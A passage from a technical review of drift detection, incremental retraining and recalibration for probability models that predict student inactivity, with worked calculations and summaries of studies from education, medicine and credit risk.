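Chance alone can make a well-calibrated model look wrong in any week. If 100 students each have a 30% risk, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. In about 95% of weeks, between 21 and 39 students will go inactive. A true rate of 35% would usually produce a result within the same range, so the university could not reliably distinguish it from 30% using a single week of data. To reduce the standard error to one percentage point, it would need about 2,100 students.

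Checking for drift every week increases the chance of a false alarm during the semester. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve weeks is 46%. Combining data from several weeks reduces the noise, but a sudden change then takes longer to detect.

Splitting the data by student group makes the estimates even noisier. A model may be miscalibrated only for part-time students, and a class of 100 might contain 15 of them. If the true rate of the predicted outcome in that group is 30%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

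### Scoring predictions as outcomes arrive

Prequential evaluation makes these comparisons in the order in which a live service would receive the results. The service must store each probability when it makes the prediction and score that figure rather than recalculate it, because the updated model has already learned from the outcome. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl also kept their models fixed for all predictions made at the same moment, so the order in which the software processed students could not affect the results.

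Most published methods for detecting drift assume that outcomes are available immediately, as Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) point out in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*. When outcomes arrive late, as exam results do, detection is delayed by at least as long. In simulations for *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) tested a method that took 1,300 cases to detect a concept drift when outcomes arrived at once, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. Meanwhile, the old model continues to make predictions. In a simulation reported in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021), delayed outcomes prolonged the periods after each drift in which a classifier was right less than half the time.

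Prequential scores measure how well the probabilities that staff received matched what happened. But they cover a series of updated models, so a poor score one week could mean that the students changed or that an update went wrong. Scoring an unchanged copy of the original model on the same outcomes would help distinguish these explanations.

### A running test of calibration

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence over time, so it can detect a small but lasting error that no single week would reveal. Factories have long used such charts to monitor production, and hospitals have used them for deaths after surgery. Franck and colleagues developed a version for calibration, which works as follows:

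1. The analyst chooses an error worth detecting, for example that the true odds are twice the predicted odds.
2. When an outcome arrives, the software calculates its probability if the suspected error is real, divides that by its probability if the prediction is right, and takes the logarithm. For a prediction of 30%, doubled odds mean a probability of 46%. A student who goes inactive therefore adds ln(0.46 / 0.30) = 0.43, and one who stays active adds ln(0.54 / 0.70) = −0.26.
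3. The software adds this number to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever the total would become negative.
4. It simulates thousands of sets of outcomes from the predicted probabilities to find how high the total would go if the model were calibrated. It then sets a limit that the total would exceed only rarely, such as 0.5% of the time at each step.
5. If the actual total exceeds the limit, the chart raises an alarm.

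In simulations with one prediction at a time and a limit of 0.5%, a calibrated model triggered a false alarm after 234 predictions on average. When the true odds were twice the predicted odds, the alarm came after 37. The charts were set to detect the exact error that occurred, which an analyst could not normally do.

Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on a neural network that distinguished photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. They trained and then recalibrated the network on photographs without birds or aeroplanes. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 photographs of the test. From number 3,501, half of the photographs showed birds or aeroplanes, and the chart raised an alarm at number 3,533. This test used a stricter limit of one false alarm in 100,000 steps.

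The correct label for an aeroplane was always "vehicle", so this is a covariate shift under the definitions used here, although the paper describes it as concept drift. The probabilities went wrong because the network had never learned from such photographs. The test made detection easier because the new subjects arrived suddenly and in large numbers, and the correct answers were available at once. Detection also depended on the type of error chosen in the first step. Charts set to detect odds that were higher than predicted, or probabilities that were too extreme, raised the alarm, while charts set to detect the opposite errors did not.

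A university would usually receive its outcomes in weekly batches. If the chance of a false alarm is limited to 0.5% per batch, the chance of at least one over twelve batches is about 6%, compared with 46% for separate weekly tests. However, the method assumes that outcomes are independent. A public holiday or a platform failure can make half a class inactive at once, and the chart may then raise an alarm over a single unusual week.

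### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm on a calibration chart is evidence that the predicted probabilities no longer match the outcomes, but it does not show whether the failure rate, the mix of students or the meaning of their behaviour has changed. Kustitskaya and colleagues investigate such causes at Pythia by attributing the model's errors to individual features, which, like the chart, requires known outcomes.

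Oda proposes a method intended to distinguish covariate shift from concept drift. It trains one classifier to separate recent cases from older ones using only their features, and a second using both features and outcomes. If the first classifier can separate them, the distribution of features, P(X), has changed. If the second does better than the first, the relation between features and outcomes, P(Y|X), has changed. When the recent and older cases hardly overlap, the method reports that they are not comparable, because no data can then show whether that relation is the same.

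In 40 simulated runs, ten of which contained no change, this method raised no false alarms, missed no changes and identified the type of change correctly every time. Conventional detectors that monitor a model's errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed. The type of change affects whether a service should retrain its model. Retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% in one simulation of concept drift, but after a covariate shift it used 2,000 labelled cases to raise accuracy by 0.2 points.

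But the method needed between 500 and 1,650 cases after a change to detect it. A course that produces 100 outcomes a week would need at least five weeks to supply that many. To detect a change sooner, a university would have to combine several courses, which may not drift in the same way. Monitoring only the model's errors can't replace the method in every case. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) cites a formal result that no detector based only on a model's loss can work for every concept drift.

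### Monitoring without outcomes

The population stability index (PSI) is a common label-free measure. An analyst divides a feature or the predicted probabilities into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin now, *s*, with the share in a reference period, *r*:

PSI = Σ (s − r) ln(s / r).

The index is 0 if the shares are identical. A common rule of thumb treats a value above 0.2 as drift, though Solozobov used 0.25 for the credit data.

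The shrinking group of students shows why this rule can mislead. At the start, 20% of the students have a predicted risk of 50% and the rest 5%. After one week, the high-risk share is 11.6% and the PSI is 0.05. The PSI rises to 0.17 after two weeks and 0.32 after three, which is well above the threshold. Ordinary dropout is therefore enough to push the PSI above the threshold, even when every predicted probability is still correct.

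Small classes also raise the PSI. With ten equally common bins and 50 students, chance alone produces a PSI of about 0.18 on average. A single empty bin can add more than 1, depending on how the software handles zeros. In the Moodle study, where some weeks had only a few dozen predictions, the median weekly PSI of the predicted probabilities was about 0.24, and the highest values were between 7.6 and 10.7. Performance did not deteriorate steadily, however. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl therefore treat the PSI as a sign that the distribution of scores has changed, not as proof of concept drift.

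Another approach, introduced in *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2022), trains a second model to imitate the main one by using the main model's predictions as training labels instead of the true outcomes. After deployment, both models receive the same new cases, and the system raises an alarm if their predictions begin to differ more often. The idea is that two models that give the same predictions on familiar inputs will probably differ on unfamiliar ones.

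The imitation method was tested on 19 data streams, none of them about students. A detector with full access to outcomes raised an alarm in 16 of the streams, and its first alarm in each was used as the reference. The imitation method missed the change in three of the 16 but raised no false alarms. A method that tested each feature separately missed none but raised false alarms in a quarter of the streams. Because the reference was itself a detector's alarm, these figures measure agreement with that detector, not success at finding known changes.

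The imitation method failed on part of a stream of bicycle rental data. There, the main model did no better than chance, but the imitator still predicted its output perfectly, so the method raised no alarm. Agreement between the two models shows only that the main model's output is predictable. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect only changes that affect the inputs.

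If the drift is label shift, the inputs can also be used to estimate the new failure rate. In the earlier example, 60% of failing students and 10% of passing students have a quiet third week, so 20% of the class will be quiet if 20% will fail, and 15% if 10% will fail. A university that sees 15% could infer a failure rate of 10% long before the exam. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) develops a method of this general kind for classifiers, whose probabilities need to be well calibrated first. If a public holiday instead makes 40% of the class quiet, the same calculation wrongly gives a failure rate of 60%.

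A service can monitor both inputs and calibration error, but the order of the checks matters. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used annual groups of loans to test a rule that first measures how much the inputs have changed. If the change is small, the rule takes no action, however large the calibration error is. This avoids needless updates, but the rule would not respond to concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. In a university, staff could respond to a change in the inputs by checking straight away for a new assessment schedule or a software update. A persistent calibration error should lead to a review even if the inputs look normal.

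## How does incremental retraining work, and how much old data should it keep?

Each method of incremental retraining has a setting that controls how long old cases influence the predictions. If that influence fades quickly, chance variation in a few weeks of data can shift the probabilities, but if it fades slowly, the probabilities may reflect how students behaved months ago. The best setting depends on how fast student behaviour is changing, which a university rarely knows in advance.

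### One outcome at a time

The simplest update is a stochastic gradient step. A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum, which is the log-odds, into a probability *p*. After each outcome, the weights change as follows:

w ← w + η (y − p) x.

Here *w* is the list of weights, *x* is the student's features (with a constant 1 for the intercept), and *y* is the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The learning rate η is a small positive number. The rule comes from the log loss, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. Its slope with respect to the weights is (p − y)x, and the update takes a small step in the opposite direction.

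Suppose a student's only non-zero feature is a quiet third week, the model predicts a 30% risk of inactivity, and η is 0.1. If the student goes inactive, the intercept and the feature's weight each rise by 0.07, and the model predicts 33% for the next such student. If the student stays active, both fall by 0.03, and the next prediction is 29%. When 30% of such students go inactive, the rises and falls cancel out on average. When the true risk is higher, the rises outweigh the falls and the predicted risk increases.

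The learning rate determines how long old data influences the model. At a learning rate of 0.1, a model that has only an intercept and predicts an outcome with a 30% risk needs roughly 50 cases to close two-thirds of a small error. But even if the risk stays constant, chance keeps moving the prediction by about 5 percentage points either way. At 0.01, the random movement shrinks to about 1.5 points, but the same correction takes about 500 cases. *OLC-WA* (Abu Shaira, Feng and colleagues, 2025) lists the need for careful tuning as a limitation of online logistic regression, because retuning a live model by hand after every drift is impractical.

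### Letting old weeks fade

Recursive least squares makes the fading of old data explicit. It fits a linear regression that minimises

Σ λ^(k − i) (yᵢ − xᵢ·w)²,

where *k* is the current period, *i* runs over all periods so far, and λ is a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Last week's errors count λ times as much as this week's, those of the week before count λ² times as much, and so on. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) gives the update, which needs none of the old cases:

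R ← λR + x xᵀ

w ← w + R⁻¹ x (y − x·w).

The matrix *R* summarises how much evidence the past data contain about each feature. The second line resembles the gradient step, with R⁻¹ in place of the learning rate. If λ is 1, old data are never discounted, so *R* keeps growing and each new case changes the weights less. *Parameter Filter-based Event-triggered Learning* (2022) points out that the estimator then eventually stops adapting, and gives 0.9 to 0.99 as typical values of λ.

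The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), so the memory is about 10 weeks at λ = 0.9 and 2 weeks at λ = 0.5. But in a long series with λ = 0.9, data more than ten weeks old still carry 35% of the total weight. The length of the memory also depends on how often the factor is applied. At λ = 0.9, it is ten terms if outcomes arrive only after each term's exams, and about ten students if the software applies the factor after every student.

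A forgetting factor can also make a model unstable, a problem that *SIFt-RLS* (2024) calls covariance windup. Suppose one feature records late submissions, and no assignment is due for ten weeks. Each week the model discounts its old evidence about that feature and receives no new evidence. At λ = 0.9, the evidence falls to 35% of its former level, so the next late submission can move the feature's weight almost three times as far as before. At λ = 0.5, it falls to a thousandth, and a single student could almost determine the weight.

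Linear regression can also predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Training with the log loss avoids this and can use the same fading weights, but exact updates then require stored cases.

### Windows, trees and resets

A service can also refit its model on a training window. An expanding window contains all the data so far. A sliding window contains only the most recent data, over a fixed length of time such as four weeks, so each new week replaces the oldest.

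Some methods adjust the window's length automatically. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, splits the window in two and compares an average, such as the model's error rate, between the two parts. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. The window grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Adaptive Random Forest for Handling Concept Drift* (AlQabbany and Azmi, 2021) describes how an adaptive random forest monitors each decision tree separately for drift. When a detector first warns of drift in a tree, the forest starts training a new tree in the background. If the detector confirms the drift, the new tree replaces the old one, and the forest keeps the trees without confirmed drift. The forest trains each tree on each new case a random number of times to keep the trees different from one another.

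The most drastic response is to discard the model and fit a new one on data from after the drift. Abu Shaira and colleagues consider this suitable for abrupt changes but not for gradual ones, because it also discards knowledge that is still correct.

### Forgetting in neural networks

A neural network uses the same weights for everything it learns, so gradient steps on new cases can overwrite what it learned from old ones. When the loss is severe, it is called catastrophic forgetting. If a network is updated only on data from weeks 5 to 8, its predictions may get worse for students who behave as many did in week 2, even if that behaviour is still associated with the same outcomes.

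Replay reduces the loss by mixing stored old cases into each update. *LibContinual* (2025) describes the general form, in which training minimises

loss on new cases + β × loss on stored cases.

A larger β preserves more of what the model learned from old data but slows its adaptation to new data. Abu Shaira and colleagues add a third term, ½‖w − w_old‖², which penalises large changes in the weights.

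Which old cases the memory keeps also matters. If each new case replaces the oldest one, the memory is a sliding window. Reservoir sampling instead gives every case so far the same chance of being in the memory, as *Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) explains. Once a memory with room for *B* cases is full, case number *i* enters with probability *B*/*i* and replaces a randomly chosen stored case. With 100 outcomes a week and room for 300 cases, at the end of week 12 the sliding window holds weeks 10 to 12, while a reservoir holds about 25 cases from every week.

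*LibContinual* lists memory use and privacy risks among the drawbacks of replay. Recursive least squares does not store individual records, which could make it easier for a university to justify.

### Noisy or late

The best number of weeks of data to keep depends on how fast the risk is changing. Suppose a university records outcomes for 100 students each week and estimates next week's risk, which is near 30%, by averaging the past few weeks. One week's average has a random error of 4.6 percentage points, and averaging over more weeks reduces it. But if the risk is rising, the average lags behind. The table combines the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

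| Window | Random error | Total error if risk rises 0.2 points a week | Total error if risk rises 1 point a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 weeks | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 10 weeks | 1.4 | 1.8 | 5.7 |

The best window is ten weeks for the slower change and three weeks for the faster one. With 1,000 students, there would be so much less random error that one week would be best for the faster change. A model with many features usually needs a longer window than in this example, because it involves estimating more than one average.

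### When exam weeks come round again

This calculation assumes that the risk keeps moving in one direction, but much of student life follows a calendar. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls a drift recurring if an earlier distribution returns, and cyclical if several return in a fixed order, as the seasons do. Keeping only recent data works badly for these kinds of drift because it discards data that will become relevant again.

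Suppose that weeks 6 and 12 are exam weeks, when heavy use of the course site means something different than it does in ordinary weeks. With λ = 0.5, the last update before week 12 gives week 6 less than 2% of the weight, although it is the most relevant week. An expanding window gives it 9%, but the fit still depends mostly on the ten ordinary weeks.

A calendar feature addresses recurring changes, such as those in exam weeks, more directly. If the input data mark which weeks have exams and the model can combine this with activity, it can learn separate risks for exam and ordinary weeks. The recurring change then becomes part of the relation the model estimates and no longer counts as drift. But the training window has to include earlier exam weeks, which will often mean keeping data from previous terms.

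Another option is to save old models and reuse them. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) argues that systems need to recall old experience as well as accumulate and forget it. It is usually hard to recognise that an old situation has returned, but this is easier for universities because they publish their exam dates in advance.

### Averaging over several windows

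In *Comparing training window selection methods for prediction in non-stationary time series*, Petersen, Haslbeck and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining several training windows works better than choosing one. They first simulated studies of 14, 28 and 56 days in which phone data predicted a person's mood several times a day. A linear formula with four features generated the mood scores. Its coefficients followed a sine wave at one of 21 speeds, from no change to one full cycle over the study.

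At each step the researchers refitted 24 models with different training windows: the last day, the last two days, all past data, and 21 windows covering 5% to 25% of the series. They also combined the models in three ways. The first was a simple average of all 24 predictions. The second, called a discrete super learner, used only the model with the lowest past error. The third, an ensemble super learner, averaged the predictions but gave more weight to models with lower past errors.

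The expanding window was best when the coefficients did not change, but its error rose sharply as they changed faster. The three combinations did best in most conditions and differed little except in the 56-day studies, where both super learners beat the simple average. Their errors were considerably lower in longer studies, partly because one full cycle of change over 56 days means much slower daily change than one over 14. With random forests instead of linear regression, the one-day and two-day windows did worst in every condition, probably because they contained too little data.

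The researchers then fitted random forests to 28 days of phone data from each of 21 university students. The features included time spent in particular apps and places, and the students rated their moods on an 11-point scale. The table gives the mean squared prediction errors.

| Method | Negative mood | Positive mood |
|---|---|---|
| Last day | 1.91 | 2.78 |
| Last two days | 1.81 | 2.48 |
| Expanding window | 1.83 | 2.40 |
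| Simple average of all windows | 1.72 | 2.37 |
| Discrete super learner | 1.84 | 2.70 |
| Ensemble super learner | 1.75 | 2.37 |
| Rolling mean, without phone data | 2.15 | 2.79 |

The simple average had the lowest error for negative mood and tied for the lowest for positive mood, but its error was only 6% lower than the expanding window's for negative mood and 1% lower for positive mood. For negative mood, the square root of the error fell from 1.35 to 1.31 points. Choosing the window with the best record did worse than using all the data, presumably because a few dozen past errors don't reliably show which window is best. The results also varied between students. The expanding window was the worst method for one of the four students whose results the paper shows separately.

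Averaging the predictions from different windows protects a service from relying entirely on a bad window, because the squared error of the average prediction can never exceed the average of the separate squared errors. The best single window may still have a lower error.

Petersen and colleagues measured squared error on mood scores, not the calibration of probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, the squared error of a predicted probability is the Brier score, which can improve without better calibration. The simulations covered only gradual change, and every mood report was available for the next update. The students provided about 154 reports each, whereas a model that predicts weekly inactivity gets about a dozen outcomes per student in a term. Such a model has to learn from many students, so the windows that work best for predicting one person's mood may not suit it.

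### How many new cases does a fresh start need?

After a sudden drift, old data may do more harm than good. A service that retrains immediately has very little new data, but one that waits keeps using the outdated model. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai (2026), in *When to Retrain After Drift*, propose a test called CALIPER that estimates when there is enough. It starts after a drift detector raises an alarm:

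1. For each new measurement, the software predicts the next one from what followed earlier measurements since the alarm.
2. It repeats the prediction with a parameter, θ, at several values. The higher θ is, the more weight goes to earlier moments that closely resemble the present one.
3. It checks that enough similar moments exist. With *d* variables, their effective number at the highest θ must be at least 3(*d* + 1).
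4. If the accumulated error never increases as θ rises, the service retrains on all the data since the alarm.

The reasoning is that when similar situations lead to similar next steps, the new data contain a regular pattern that a model can learn. With the Moodle study's 22 features, the third step would require an effective sample size of 69 similar moments, and the total number of cases would have to be larger.

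Fujiwara and colleagues tested CALIPER on recordings of human movement, a simulated chemical plant, car sensors and simulated chaotic systems. They compared it with retraining on a fixed number of cases (128, 512 or 2,048) and with an incremental baseline that never retrained from scratch. The table gives the mean squared errors for a small neural network, with ADWIN as the drift detector.

| Update method | Human movement | Chemical plant |
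|---|---|---|
| 128 new cases | 9.9 | 2.04 |
| 512 new cases | 23.9 | 1.80 |
| 2,048 new cases | 11.0 | 2.26 |
| CALIPER | 7.1 | 1.79 |
| Incremental updates | 412.6 | 3.70 |

Of the fixed sizes, 512 cases worked best for the chemical plant and worst for human movement, so a size that works in one setting may fail in another. On the movement data, the incremental network had an average absolute error of 8.5 and a squared error of 412.6. The squared error is very large by comparison, which suggests that a small share of extreme errors accounts for much of it and that the updates had become unstable.

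The paper concludes that CALIPER consistently outperforms incremental updates, but its full results include exceptions. On the chemical plant data, incremental updates had lower error with kernel ridge regression (1.78 against 2.05) and with an ensemble of randomised trees (1.53 against 1.82). On the car data, they had lower error with a transformer, a larger neural network (1.87 against 2.07). The comparison supports retraining from scratch after some sudden drifts, particularly when the alternative is plain gradient steps.

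None of these data came from students, and the study did not measure calibration. A course with 100 outcomes a week would need just over a week to collect 128 cases, about five weeks for 512, and more than 20 weeks for 2,048, which is longer than most terms. CALIPER tests only whether past values in a series predict the next ones. In forecasting, those next values are the outcome, but a model of exam failure has to learn how behaviour relates to exam results that are not yet known. Click data could pass the test long before anyone knew whether that relationship had changed.

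### Updates that distort the probabilities

An update can make calibrated probabilities wrong even when the students have not changed. A common cause is class balancing, which makes both outcomes equally frequent in the training data. Some replay methods balance the classes by design. The memory in *Continual Prototype Evolution* (2020) reserves the same space for every class, whatever its frequency in the stream, and *Rethinking Experience Replay* proposes a version of reservoir sampling that removes cases from the most common class. This keeps rare classes in the memory, which helps when a network has to recognise many kinds of image, but in a risk model it replaces the real frequency of the outcome with an artificial one.

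Suppose 10% of students fail and a model trains on a memory in which half the cases are failures. Balancing the cases this way raises the odds of failure in the training data from 1/9 to 1, so it multiplies every student's predicted odds by 9. Unless the service applies the odds correction for label shift, a student with a true risk of 10% gets a score of 0.5, one with 5% gets 0.32, and one with 30% gets 0.79. If each update instead mixes equal numbers of balanced old cases and ordinary new ones, 30% of the training cases are failures and the student with a 10% risk gets 0.30. Changing the mixture between updates would therefore change the scores, and staff could mistake this for a change in the students.

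Most of the direct evidence comes from medical prediction models. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated logistic regressions with three ways of balancing the data: randomly discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones, and SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. When 10% of cases had the outcome, balancing produced median calibration intercepts of −2.1 or lower. This fits the theory well, since balancing multiplies the odds by 9 and should therefore give an intercept of −ln 9, or −2.2. Balancing did not improve ranking, and moving the alert threshold instead gave a similar trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. Re-estimating only the intercept on the original data corrected the average error in almost every scenario.

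*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) found the same distortion in models retrained on real data from 605,842 patients across ten clinical datasets. Balancing hardly changed the AUC, but it raised the median Brier score by between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the method. In one dataset, where 11% of patients had coronary artery disease, duplicating those cases left a logistic regression's AUC at 0.76 but raised its Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201.

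Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that the odds correction works after random discarding but not after SMOTE, because SMOTE's artificial cases also change what the rare class looks like. Before correction, however, SMOTE did less damage. In Liu's tests of tree-based models on five public datasets, it raised the expected calibration error from 0.052 to 0.061, while random discarding raised it to 0.186. In the most unbalanced dataset, discarding left only about 50 training cases, which explains most of the very large error there. Researchers can easily overlook such effects. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 71 empirical studies and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

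In the Moodle data, where inactivity followed 38% of predictions, balancing the memory would raise a predicted risk of 30% to about 41%. There is little reason to balance it when the outcome is this common. If a service stores extra examples of a rare outcome, it can restore the original frequencies by weighting each stored case during training in inverse proportion to its chance of being kept.

Some update rules also lose calibration because they rescale the model's weights. Abu Shaira and colleagues fit a new linear classifier to each batch and blend it with the old one, after rescaling both sets of feature weights to length 1. This preserves the direction of the boundary between the two classes, which is enough for accuracy, but the length of the weights determines how close the probabilities get to 0 or 1. Shrinking the length from 3 to 1 could turn a log-odds of 3 into 1, and a probability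 of 95% into 73%, without changing which class the model predicts.

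## When is it enough to correct the probabilities and leave the model alone?

Recalibration is enough when drift changes the size of students' risks but not their order. If the order has changed, the model has to change. Recalibration is also often safer when a university has few new outcomes, because it estimates one or two parameters, while a full refit may estimate dozens.

### Four repairs

In the table, *f* is the model's probability and *L* is its log-odds, ln[f / (1 − f)].

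| Repair | New output | Numbers to estimate | Drift it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept shift | log-odds a + L | 1 | Everyone's odds change by the same factor, as in label shift |
| Platt scaling | log-odds a + bL | 2 | Probabilities also become too extreme or too cautious |
| Isotonic regression | probability g(f), where g never decreases | Up to one per distinct score | Any distortion that keeps students in the same order |
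| Full refit of a logistic regression | log-odds w₀ + w·x | One per feature, plus the intercept | The order changes too, and the features can capture the new one |

An intercept shift adds a constant *a* to every student's predicted log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e^a. The analyst chooses *a* so that the corrected probabilities in a recent sample add up to the number of cases that occurred.

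Platt scaling uses the same formula as the calibration intercept and slope, but it changes the probabilities instead of checking them. Franck and colleagues write it in odds, as new odds = δ × (old odds)^γ. With δ = 1, a slope γ of 0.5 turns odds of 9 into 3, or 90% into 75%. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) gives another version, which uses the probability *f* instead of its log-odds. The log-odds version leaves a well-calibrated model unchanged when the intercept *a* is 0 and the slope *b* is 1, but no values of *a* and *b* do this exactly in the version that uses *f*.

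Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function *g* that minimises Σ (yᵢ − g(fᵢ))². It sorts the cases by score and, wherever a higher score has a lower observed rate than the score below it, merges the two and gives both their combined rate. The result is a step function, with each step's rate estimated only from the cases in that step. With ten steps and risks near 20%, a standard error of 5 percentage points per step requires about 640 outcomes in total.

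Isotonic regression is most dangerous at the two ends of its step function. If the ten students the model scores lowest all stay active, it may give such students a risk of exactly 0%, even though ten students with an 11% risk would all stay active nearly a third of the time. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested corrections to a tree-based model on 15 datasets, using a measure of dangerous overconfidence. By that measure, the model was risky on 6 datasets without correction, 3 with Platt scaling and 11 with isotonic regression. Rahman and Tabassum preferred isotonic regression for its flexibility, but they had a whole year of loans for each fit.

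### One number from 100 outcomes

Suppose that after a mid-term break, a model's odds of inactivity are twice the true odds for every student. In a class of 100, it gives 60 students a 20% risk and 40 students a 50% risk, so it predicts 32 cases. Halving the odds gives the true risks of 11% and 33%, so 20 cases should be expected. If 20 students do go inactive, the fitted shift is *a* = −0.69, which halves the odds and corrects every probability.

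Chance will usually make the count a little higher or lower. The standard error of *a* is 1/√Σp(1 − p), where *p* is each student's true risk, and here it is 0.26. For a student with a true risk of 33%, the corrected probability is typically wrong by about 6 percentage points, while the uncorrected one is wrong by 17.

The slope is harder to estimate. With Platt scaling on the same 100 outcomes, its standard error is 0.38, so a slope that should be 1 could easily come out at 0.6 or 1.4. Reducing this error to 0.1 would take about 1,500 outcomes.

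A full refit with the Moodle study's 22 features would estimate 23 numbers from 20 cases of inactivity. By a standard approximation, estimating *k* numbers from *n* cases adds about k/(2n) to the average log loss on new cases. The table compares this increase with the added loss from changing nothing.

| Repair | Log loss above that of the true risks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.040 |
| Intercept shift | 0.005 |
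| Platt scaling | 0.010 |
| Full refit | 0.115 |

The refit adds nearly three times as much loss as leaving the wrong probabilities in place, and it would need about 290 outcomes to do equally well. The approximation also underestimates the refit's loss when there are so few cases. A regression with this many weights might even separate the 20 inactive students from the other 80 perfectly, which would push its probabilities to 0 and 1.

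Adding outcomes from before the break would stabilise the weights but also bring back the old odds. A better compromise is shrinkage, which pulls the new weights towards the recalibrated old ones. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, concluded that small updates are preferable and that extensive revision needs shrinkage and a relatively large sample.

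One hundred outcomes are enough to fit the shift but not to check the corrected model thoroughly. In *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*, Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005) suggest testing a model on at least 100 new cases with the outcome and 100 without it. At 20 cases with the outcome a week, reaching 100 takes five weeks.

### Refitting on too little data

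Most comparisons of these repairs on real data come from medicine, and their results agree with the arithmetic. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) updated a model that estimates whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. Of the patients used to build the model, 20% had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of the 278 men in a screening programme. The model's probabilities were far too low for the second group, but its calibration slope was 1.01, so shifting the intercept by 2.58 was enough to correct them. Refitting all seven weights on the 278 men gave an estimated slope of 0.86 for new patients, and refitting on only the first 100 gave 0.76. Both refits made the probabilities too extreme.

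*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) applied such updates every quarter from 2010 to 2015 to a model that predicted death within a year of a lung transplant. An average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, and refitting the model meant estimating 15 numbers.

| Quarterly update | Brier score | AUC | Calibration slope |
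|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

Refitting on a single quarter of data made the calibration slope much worse and also worsened the ranking. With eight quarters of data, refitting performed as well as recalibration but no better. Recalibration changed the AUC slightly because the correction differed between quarters, which changes how patients from different quarters compare. The test favoured every update because it used one quarter's deaths to update the model for the next quarter's patients, whereas a hospital would have to wait a year to learn of those deaths.

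The pattern is similar in younger people. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports that refitting a screening score on 250 labelled responses lowered its AUC by about 0.04 in each of four survey years. The typical update sample contained only 19 to 27 reported attempts.

Even when a refit improves a model, recalibration alone may achieve most of the gain. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, the Brier score of a model of early pregnancy outcomes was 0.172. Updating the intercepts lowered it to 0.165, updating the slopes too lowered it to 0.158, and a refit lowered it to 0.157. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* found that for patients with COVID-19, correcting only the intercept was almost as good as correcting both the intercept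 and the slope.

### When the order has changed

A monotone correction can't put students back in the right order. Suppose a model gives three groups of equal size risks of going inactive of 10%, 30% and 60%. The third group has few clicks, and its true risk falls to 20% after the lecturer makes recordings downloadable, while the other two risks stay the same. Isotonic regression leaves the first group at 10% and merges the other two at 25%. The new probabilities are calibrated, since 25% of the merged group go inactive, but staff can no longer tell the students with a 30% risk from those with a 20% risk. Separating them requires a new weight for clicks.

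Platt scaling can reverse a model's ranking of cases if its slope becomes negative, but it cannot otherwise reorder them. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, simulated a stream of 6,000 cases in which the inputs moved steadily away from the training data. Near the end, the model's predictions were almost the opposite of the truth, and a negative slope raised accuracy from 24% to 88%. In an earlier stretch, where the ranking was only partly wrong, the correction raised accuracy from 43% to 62%.

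A model can therefore be well calibrated and still predict poorly. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models for surgical patients over ten years and updated them whenever monitoring showed that calibration had worsened. For the models of death and pneumonia, the updates stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), recalibration removed 64 to 93% of the calibration error of models whose AUC was only 0.62 to 0.66. This reduction is an upper limit on what a lender could achieve, because the correction used outcomes from the period it was predicting.

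### Updating the correction after every outcome

Online recalibration updates *a* and *b* as each outcome arrives. It is the online logistic regression described earlier with the model's log-odds as the only feature, so it has only two parameters to learn.

*Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) describes an influential method for correcting clinical risk predictions as outcomes arrive. The method starts with a probability distribution over possible corrections, centred on the initial one, and updates it by Bayes' theorem after each outcome. A narrow starting distribution keeps the corrected predictions close to the original model's, while a wide one lets them change faster. A second version also allows for a small chance at every step that the right correction has just changed.

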